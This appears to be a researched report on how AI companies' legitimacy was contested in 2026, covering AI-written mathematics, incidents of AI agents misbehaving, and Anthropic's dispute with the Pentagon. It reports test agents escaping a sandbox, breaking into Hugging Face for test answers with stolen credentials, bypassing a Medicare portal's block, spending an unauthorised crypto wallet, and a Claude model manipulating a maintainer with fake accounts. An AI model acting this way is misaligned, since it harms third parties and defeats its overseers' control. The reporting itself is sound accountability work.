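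A machine's proof would not have stopped him from playing with cubes, and people can still study the proof. The harm the medallists fear depends on how many results arrive at once and on whether people still want to work through them. They offer no measurements, and write only that mass production "could destroy fertile ground". They ask mathematicians, AI companies and society to address the issues urgently, but set no rules that would tell a willing company what to do differently.

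### The October release

More specific demands came from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which OpenAI had helped bring about. After the declaration, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an advisory board, and they agreed with the company to form an independent group instead. Its nine members are unpaid. Hairer, a member who signed the declaration, writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that OpenAI's response to the declaration was the original impetus for the group. The group's task was urgent because OpenAI had announced on September 21 that its model had solved more than 100 further problems, without saying which.

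AGMAI collected over 600 replies from mathematicians and published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), eight days later. It begins with a request that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. The rest is for companies that continue this testing.

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. It wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on AGMAI's recommendations, and it followed some of them. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI left out the model's name and the prompts.

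| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use | Refused, calling such tests important for building tools for scientists |
| Publish the model's name and the prompts | Published neither |
| Summarise the reasoning behind each result and estimate its cost | Published 10 summaries and estimates of computing, on average about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
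| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Said it had posed about 4,000 problems, but did not list the failures |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Formalised about 42% of the main results |
| Pay for the work of understanding the results | Promised workshops and conferences, without dates |

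The 4,000 problems do not give a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing 722. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited its own audit with finding the problems, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

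Only three of the papers were withdrawn, and the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the 722 to be correct or fixable. Still, the errors support the medallists' complaint about haste. Alex Townsend of Cornell, quoted in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), thought OpenAI should have announced the computer-checked manuscripts first. But the medallists would also have worried about 722 flawless papers that nobody understood, so the reactions of people who tried to read the papers are a better test of the medallists' concern.

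Mathematicians' reactions varied. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own area, and found seven of them relevant. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. A colleague of Melissa Lee at Monash University could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. More positively, Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the papers he read cited other people's work better than before, and Michael Douglas of Harvard saw the start of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. After a few weeks it was too early to know whether the results would enrich the subject or go unused in the repository, but the first readers found them hard to absorb.

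### Who gets the credit

Mathematicians have few ways to punish a company, but they control much of the recognition in their field. The Leiden text calls for credit and responsibility to stay with humans. But Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) that OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

Readers use authorship to decide whom to credit and whom to hold responsible. A company can take responsibility, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the three papers, but it cannot honestly say that it understands all the others. Naming Claude credits the system that did the work, but Claude has no career to lose if the proof is wrong, so Anthropic still has to answer for it. The Leiden rule on human authorship is also difficult to apply to such work. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results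 from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all of the October results came from one agent answering one prompt. A human author of such a paper would have contributed the prompt, which mathematicians would hardly call a proof. Gowers, who attended the Leiden workshop, objects to the clause on human authorship, according to Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really*.

AGMAI asks companies to search the literature and cite whoever first introduced an idea, even if the model found it independently. Mathematicians in Buckmaster's position could then get a citation without first having to prove copying, though this would not settle whether OpenAI copied him.

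### Useful results and professional status

One reply to the medallists is that a theorem is useful whoever proves it. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*, an article from The Economist, says it is hard to argue that extra knowledge leaves humanity worse off, and asks whether the mathematicians are arguing from self-interest. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians already rely on proofs too long for any one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups. He adds that measuring longitude once took enormous effort and brought great rewards, but nobody mourns that GPS now does it.

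The comparison with longitude assumes that mathematicians mainly want answers, which is in dispute. Sailors wanted to know where they were, and GPS gives them that, but the medallists say that mathematicians mainly want more than a bare answer. Gowers disagrees. He writes that some mathematicians seek understanding in order to solve problems, while others solve problems in order to understand, and he worried that the letter would imply to many of them, including him, that their temperament was wrong. He disclosed that OpenAI had given him early access to models but had never paid him. Gowers agrees that mathematics is in crisis, but his objection shows that part of the profession does not share the norm the medallists were applying.

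The suspicion that mathematicians are protecting their status is harder to assess. When an interviewer asked Rodrigo Ochigame, another Leiden author, whether mathematicians were defending an outdated profession, he replied that mathematics is an ancient form of culture that no technology will make obsolete. Silicon Reckoner's *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics* treats this as the last word, but mathematicians guarding their status might give the same answer. The conditions they set for accepting a company's result are better evidence. AGMAI would treat such a result like any other if a mathematician fully understands it, submits it to a journal and gives talks about it. A guild protecting its members would be unlikely to offer outsiders the same route. The Leiden rule on credit looks more protective, since it excludes automated systems no matter how good their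 work becomes.

### What the objection is to, and what changed

None of these groups asked companies not to build models that can prove theorems, and the medallists write that AI could improve and speed up genuine mathematical study. AGMAI's complaint about private models would disappear if OpenAI released the model, which the company says it is working to do. The mathematicians wanted wider access to the ability, whereas in cryptography OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted access to what their models found. So the ability to solve famous problems has not come to be seen as illegitimate in itself. The medallists object mainly to using such problems as a benchmark, and AGMAI objects to that and to careless release.

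OpenAI changed how it releases results. In September it announced solutions to more than 100 problems without naming them, and in October it published manuscripts, computer-checked proofs and some cost figures. No law required this, and OpenAI named AGMAI's advice as an influence, so the evidence that censure worked is stronger here than it was for xAI's model card. OpenAI also had commercial reasons, since it hopes scientists will use its models. It did not change the practice the medallists had objected to, and said it would keep testing internal models on mathematics.

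OpenAI faced little pressure. The Association for Human Mathematics called on mathematicians to stop working with the company, describing the release of over 700 files at once as a demonstration of power. Inc. Russia reported that OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech after researchers there criticised it, but no other outlet appears to have confirmed this. The Leiden rule on authorship did not stop Anthropic from listing Claude as an author, which it was still doing in November.

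### Changing what the profession rewards

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed with the medallists that understanding matters most, but thought they had blamed the wrong party. He wrote that universities and journals have rewarded people for producing papers for decades, and that it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing them.

Theoretical computer scientists, whose work is close to mathematics, have begun to change what they reward. The program committee of STOC, one of their leading conferences, explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, each author may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Each must come with a video in which an author explains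 the work, because a correct proof of an important theorem is no longer good evidence that its author understands it. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The committee does not condemn any company, and its rules apply whether or not an author used AI.

Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard that October and took a similar position. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that departments change their incentives as the relative merits of different kinds of scholarly work shift, and that mathematicians build partnerships with industry. Unlike a boycott, such changes do not depend on any AI company's cooperation, but they may not reduce the growing number of papers. By November, STOC had publicly listed 1,665 submissions, at least double the number for either of the two previous conferences.

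## OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, two months before OpenAI's Navier-Stokes announcement, models that the company was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site that had disabled GPT-4chan four years earlier. OpenAI had not intended this, unlike the actions the mathematicians objected to, but it still had to answer for it.

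OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype hacking problems, and switched off safeguards that keep customers from using its models to hack. The models were not supposed to reach the open internet, but they found an unknown flaw in software and used it to get online. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI (2026) says all the evidence suggests that the models were "hyperfocused" on the test.

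Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew who was behind the attack. The disclosure describes the intruder as an autonomous AI agent, a program that carries out a long task without a person directing each step. The agent accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

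Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. The company wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, wrote that OpenAI learned of the hack from Hugging Face weeks later. That is hard to reconcile with the dates, since only about nine days separate the escape, around July 12, from the admission on July 21. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters' sources, who said that OpenAI knew nothing until the attack was over. By every account, Hugging Face, not OpenAI, stopped the attack on its systems. The failure is also hard to blame on bad luck, since Axios (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the breach.

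### Praise, and the charge of marketing

Some observers praised OpenAI for its frankness. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thanked the company and said he strongly believed it had meant no harm, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His forgiveness mattered because he had the best claim to be angry. He also had some reason to be friendly, because OpenAI was admitting his company to a programme that gives trusted defenders its models for security work. He later asked OpenAI for "radical transparency".

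Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing". According to The National, she complained that OpenAI had presented the incident as a partnership when Hugging Face had actually caught an intruder and learned who it was. She had expected someone to go to prison, but the press was instead discussing what the models could do.

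The announcement partly supports her. OpenAI put the word "partner" in the headline, included a chart of its models' growing hacking ability, and encouraged security teams to apply for access to the models. However, it admitted that it had left safeguards off and that its models had used stolen credentials, which companies don't normally advertise. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, said that if he had committed a computer crime, lawyers would have written his press release. OpenAI apparently did not expect anyone to treat it as a criminal. That is a sign of what Suchman called cognitive legitimacy, since the company could assume that people would classify the break-in as a "research accident".

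David Krueger, founder of the advocacy group Evitable, had a more basic objection. "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it," he said in a comment quoted by Common Dreams, adding that he would celebrate when the company stopped putting his life at risk. A better announcement might have satisfied Gebru, but Krueger would have rejected any that left OpenAI building the same kind of models.

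Other critics disagreed about who had done the hacking. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute said that the AI itself was the attacker. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the word "rogue" because people had given the models both the task and the tools. Both descriptions are accurate, but Khlaaf's keeps attention on the company's choices. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute compared OpenAI to a chemical firm whose product eats through its container and spills into the neighbourhood, and said nobody would admire the chemical. His comparison implies a rule of conduct that whoever makes a dangerous thing must contain it. Under that rule, a company could keep making dangerous things if it contained them better.

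If critics give no credit for disclosure, companies have less reason to disclose. Krueger's answer does not address this problem. But the credit OpenAI deserved depended on how much it disclosed and how soon, and its peers were dissatisfied with both. Executives elsewhere in the industry demanded details, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions, according to Fortune (2026). When Hugging Face published a 23-page report later that month, OpenAI added seven bullet points, by Fortune's count, to its original post and promised more after a review.

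### The list of incidents

The review turned up many more cases, but outsiders found some of them first. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki that spring, and that company officials knew and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had made them public.

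On September 16 OpenAI published six more cases and a framework for reporting "misalignment", its term for models acting in ways their developers did not intend. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* explains that any employee may now flag a case and ask for publication, but technical staff decide whether to publish it. The framework is the clearest change that outside criticism produced. OpenAI had promised reporting criteria in response to the row over the wiki, and no law required them.

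By mid-October the public list had 19 entries. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had blocked it. Its written reasoning includes several questions about whether this was ethical, but it went ahead. In another, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, on the grounds that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

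The list gives critics more to quote and makes OpenAI look worse than a company that publishes nothing. OpenAI warned that the incidents are individual instances and do not show how often models misbehave, but they show that the Hugging Face break-in was not an isolated accident. Readers can know this only because OpenAI published them.

### The Medicare portal

The incident that most damaged OpenAI's relations with a government involved less hacking than the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI handled it worse. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. On June 19, an internal agent running without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.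 OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by August 12. On September 10, they emailed an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public.

Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. The Australian government was therefore responsible for some of the delay, but OpenAI had already taken at least four weeks to send the email.

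Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, telephoned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then told reporters that the company had taken "way too long". KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) quotes his deputy, Richard Marles, who conceded that the information was not very sensitive and had not been "behind a particularly high fence". Marles was troubled that the agent had bypassed the site's protection without anyone asking it to.

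The Australian government found no loss of personal information, yet it went further than any audience that had judged xAI's model card. In November it accepted every recommendation of a rapid review. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* lists a duty to report incidents, a regulator able to impose significant penalties, and possible changes to the criminal law. The bill is due in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a reporting duty, and acknowledged that notifying victims was still voluntary.

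The plan had causes besides the breach. Canberra was already in dispute with American technology companies over copyright, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Labor government had been considering AI legislation. The breach gave the government a local example and a reason to add mandatory reporting.

### Pauses, departures and prosecutors

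OpenAI twice stopped training some of its models. The first stop followed the Hugging Face breach and lasted two weeks for the models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that the company's largest planned training run remained on hold, and that the new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. These were real sacrifices, and xAI made none like them over its late model card. Censure may not have been the reason for them, though. According to Axios, agents had also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, which any company would want to fix.

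In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on American government websites, and within hours it announced another pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards. It resumed on October 1, less than a week later. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the immediate cause of the pause was a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws it found. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had not verified the company's repairs to the weaknesses they had found in an earlier review.

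OpenAI also withheld a new version of its flagship model that month because it fell short on safety. British academics welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but gave the company little credit. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's thought it odd that anyone debated the decision, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted independent oversight so that these decisions would not depend on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield complained that less was changing as companies talked more about slowing down.

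On October 1, the day training resumed, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three members of its safety team, whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. They had allegedly passed it to an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI Ousts Three Safety Researchers for Allegedly Mishandling 'Sensitive Information'* (Wright, 2026). Two weeks earlier, the company had written that decisions about AI must rest on evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves". The departures made OpenAI's own disclosures harder to trust, though they do not prove hypocrisy. An employer can favour publication and still forbid staff to publish on their own authority, and it also matters whether the material concerned danger to the public or only trade secrets. Wright also mentions reports that the company had not been fully transparent with the auditors it invited to study the Hugging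 Face attack.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describes allegations that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints concern what the chatbot told its users, and Florida sued before the breach, so they are poor evidence of how much the breach hurt OpenAI's reputation. But they show that the company was losing the confidence of several audiences at once, for different reasons.

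European regulators responded to the agents' actions. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers internal testing, which would put the most serious incidents outside the law.

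### Whether Anthropic got off more lightly

Anthropic has a reputation as the cautious developer, but its models did similar things. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real and unrelated person. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

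This was worse than the Hugging Face case in one respect, because the model tried to manipulate a particular person. But the institute shared the responsibility, since it had designed the test, left internet access on and switched the cyber safeguards off. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had built the environment that failed, and its models got into another company's systems. A fair judge who had never heard of either developer would probably blame OpenAI more.

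The institute's incident was not Anthropic's only one, as the company also admitted that Claude had hacked three companies. Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm, headlined its article on the admission "Real worry or marketing?", applying Gebru's suspicion of OpenAI to Anthropic, which had the better reputation. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) discussed Anthropic's pause alongside OpenAI's. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, opened an investigation of both companies, and the European Commission planned to investigate both.

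A good reputation therefore did not keep regulators away. It may have softened what people said, but the harshest criticism of OpenAI was mostly about late notification, incomplete accounts and the wiki it kept quiet about, and those complaints would have been fair against any company. Reputation could still have had an effect, but the incidents differed in too many ways to separate it from the effect of the facts.

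### Social licence

Politicians and executives sometimes say that an industry needs a "social licence", meaning the public's informal permission to operate. The phrase spread from mining in the late 1990s. A mining company could hold every permit the state required and still lose its mine if people living nearby blocked the road. Social licence is therefore legitimacy as the public perceives it, and it has force because people can block what they object to.

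In a statement on Anthony Albanese's website, Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister in his government, called for a "clear and enforceable social licence for AI". An enforceable licence would be an ordinary legal one. Charlton may have meant that government should turn public expectations into law, as it now proposes to do with incident reports, but then the obligation would come from the law and the term "social licence" would add little.

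Polls are the usual measure of social licence, but what they measure depends on the question. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half were more concerned, up from 37% in 2021, and a tenth were more excited. The shift is large, but the question was about feelings and did not name a company. To measure social licence, a pollster would have to ask whether a named company should be allowed to continue operating. To learn how the breach affected it, the pollster would have to ask similar people that question before and after July 2026.

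Data centres offer a better test, because neighbours can refuse them. The tracking project Data Center Watch estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects in the second quarter of 2025, more than in all the earlier quarters it had counted combined. That November, Georgia's voters removed two Republican members of the commission that regulates the state's electricity, after a campaign about power bills in which data centres were a prominent issue. The industry therefore faced serious local opposition a year before any agent entered Hugging Face.

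Their grievances were mostly about electricity, water, noise and land. Someone who fights a data centre over a power bill may use ChatGPT every day, and might welcome the same building two counties away. Such opponents can delay the industry without taking any view on whether its models are safe. Local grievances and concerns about safety can become linked, however. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) connects the Medicare breach with closer scrutiny of data-centre approvals and of the industry's social licence. A government that already distrusts a company can easily act on that distrust when it considers the company's planning application.

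Users did not leave in large enough numbers to slow the companies down, so pressure from customers alone would not have made OpenAI change its conduct. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, less than two months after admitting the breach, and by December more than a billion people were using AI of some kind. Many had no reason to connect a hacking test with the chatbot that drafts their letters. Others use AI because an employer or a school expects it, so their use is little evidence that they approve. Growth in use is evidence of pragmatic legitimacy at most.

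### One company or the whole industry

People blamed OpenAI for its conduct but proposed remedies that would apply to other AI companies too. Albanese's complaint about the late email concerned only OpenAI, but his bill will cover all AI companies. Marles called the breach a warning about technology "being developed without safeguards". Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded to the Hugging Face disclosure by calling for mandatory testing and incident reports across the industry. In November several nonprofits sued five companies together to halt frontier development.

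OpenAI encouraged this reading. In September it wrote that the industry had not solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and Altman backed the slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for. With 19 incidents on its list, OpenAI benefits from describing them as an industry-wide problem, but Anthropic's disclosures suggest that this description is largely right about how the models behaved. It is less convincing about notification, because OpenAI could have notified the Australian government in August without solving any research problem.

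US President Donald Trump drew neither conclusion. Asked about restraint after the September pause, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. For an American developer, his acceptance matters more than Australia's, and OpenAI does not seem to have lost much of it over the breach.

Regulators elsewhere had to rely on what companies told them. The European Commission planned to investigate two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Its plans did not cover any developer that had found the same behaviour in its own logs but kept quiet.

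## Anthropic, the Pentagon and two refused uses

The governments that criticised OpenAI over its agents wanted the company to control its models more tightly. Earlier in 2026, the American government had punished Anthropic for trying to control too much, because the company would not let the military use Claude in two ways. Both Anthropic and the American government said they were acting responsibly.

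Technology workers had fought over military AI before. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the software. When Google's staff learned of this in 2018, several thousand signed a letter saying that the company should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. It also published AI principles, promising not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, though it kept other military work.

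Other contractors, including Palantir, continued working on Maven, so the protest changed Google's actions much more than the Pentagon's capabilities. In February 2025 Google deleted the promise. Two senior Google executives wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

### "All lawful uses"

Anthropic was already heavily involved in defence work by then. Through a partnership with Palantir, it was for a time the only company whose model the Pentagon allowed for classified work, according to Urwin (2026), in *The Pentagon Has Officially Blacklisted Anthropic. Here's Why*. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting,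 and in July 2025 an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, defense secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. Relations worsened after news came out that the military had used Claude in capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, also complained that one of the company's executives had questioned Claude's use in a military operation.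 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would ever hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, pointing out that one threat implied Claude was a danger and the other that it was indispensable.

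At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using technology from Anthropic, which he called a "radical left, woke company". About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred any firm that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

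### Two courts

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 with a preliminary injunction, and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label in April and ruled for the Pentagon in September.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | U.S. District Court, Northern District of California | U.S. Court of Appeals, D.C. Circuit |
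| Law behind the label | A defence procurement law from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What the judges thought the law requires | An adversary that may sabotage a system | A supplier that may manipulate a system, whatever its motive |
| Why they thought the government acted | To punish public criticism | Over a contract term it considered essential |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two judges to one |

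Lin found little support for the label. The government's entire written case was a four-page memorandum that Michael had finished three days after Hegseth's post. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it and that the Pentagon tests each new version before use. Michael also wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin took this as direct evidence of retaliation for speech.

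*Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the government's lawyers said in July, in reply on testing, that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot inspect them as it would a piece of hardware. This is a fair point, since nobody can test a model in every possible situation. But it applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. Its remaining argument was its distrust of Anthropic in particular.

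The majority in Washington thought this distrust reasonable. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users, and that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could fear Anthropic would design future versions to refuse more. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the 2018 law depends on what a supplier does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Henderson is more convincing on trust, because a supplier planning sabotage would be unlikely to announce its objections beforehand. Still, a supplier with strong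 moral views about its customer's missions is more likely than an indifferent one to train its model to refuse them.

Together, the two rulings let the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but other agencies may use it and contractors may buy it for the rest of their business. Neither case had ended by late November. The government had appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, where both sides agreed to wait for the Washington ruling, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* predicted that it would appeal the August decision too. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had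 reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Who should decide

The government's argument does not depend on Anthropic being hostile. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain one, but none of them chose Anthropic's executives. If the law permits a military use, a supplier that forbids it substitutes its own judgement for the lawmakers'. An army would struggle to plan if each of its suppliers kept a list of forbidden missions.

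Someone also has to interpret the restrictions, sometimes during a war. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the two sides had already argued over whether the contract barred Claude from a current overseas operation. Michael said that Anthropic offered to consider exceptions if officials called in real time, which would work poorly for soldiers under fire. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) he objects to a supplier of critical systems keeping control over lawful uses.

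Anthropic conceded much of this. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. A refusal to sell is not a veto if the customer can buy elsewhere. Anthropic's refusal came close to a veto while Claude was the only model cleared for classified work, but Hegseth himself said he had many other vendors. The government's argument is therefore a good reason to drop Anthropic, but a bad reason to forbid a company that makes aircraft parts from using Claude for its payroll, as Hegseth's post did.

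Amodei gave a different reason for each refusal. He thought today's AI was too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons and would endanger both soldiers and civilians. He acknowledged that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them reliable. This objection would no longer apply if the technology improved enough.

Better technology would strengthen Amodei's objection to mass surveillance. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but powerful AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, for the whole population at once. Amodei argued that this is legal only because the law has not caught up. This is a weakness of the "all lawful uses" standard, which protects people only as well as existing law does.

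Military officers can reasonably say that they know more than a software company about acceptable failure rates in weapons. Anthropic answered that it knows how its own models fail. The surveillance argument is more vulnerable to the complaint about unelected executives, since Amodei was calling a legal practice wrong. But people may decline to take part in legal activities they think are wrong, and his refusal left the government free to ask Congress, the courts or another company.

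Some critics thought Anthropic had refused too little, because its rule against mass surveillance protects only Americans and Amodei supported using AI for foreign intelligence. One commenter in the forum thread *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) opposed mass surveillance of people of any nationality, but complained that Anthropic's critics often ignored the hard trade-offs the company faced.

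Neither side defended the two uses. According to the German broadcaster DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote on the day of Amodei's statement that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. Finnemore and Sikkink look for norms in the excuses people make, and by that method Parnell's denial is good evidence that American officials recognise a norm against both uses. The officials disagreed with Anthropic about whether a supplier may enforce that norm. They may also have disagreed about what the terms cover, since an official could call buying location records lawful intelligence work where Amodei would call it surveillance.

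### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Trump's order, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had at first supported Anthropic's refusal. According to Urwin, OpenAI said its models could not be used for mass surveillance of Americans, autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scoring. The Pentagon had just broken with Anthropic over the first two uses.

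OpenAI said it protected these limits with more than contract terms. Its models would run only in the cloud, it would keep control of its safety systems, and its own security-cleared staff would be involved. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, argued that these arrangements matter more than contract language because nobody can build a cloud-only model directly into a weapon or a sensor.

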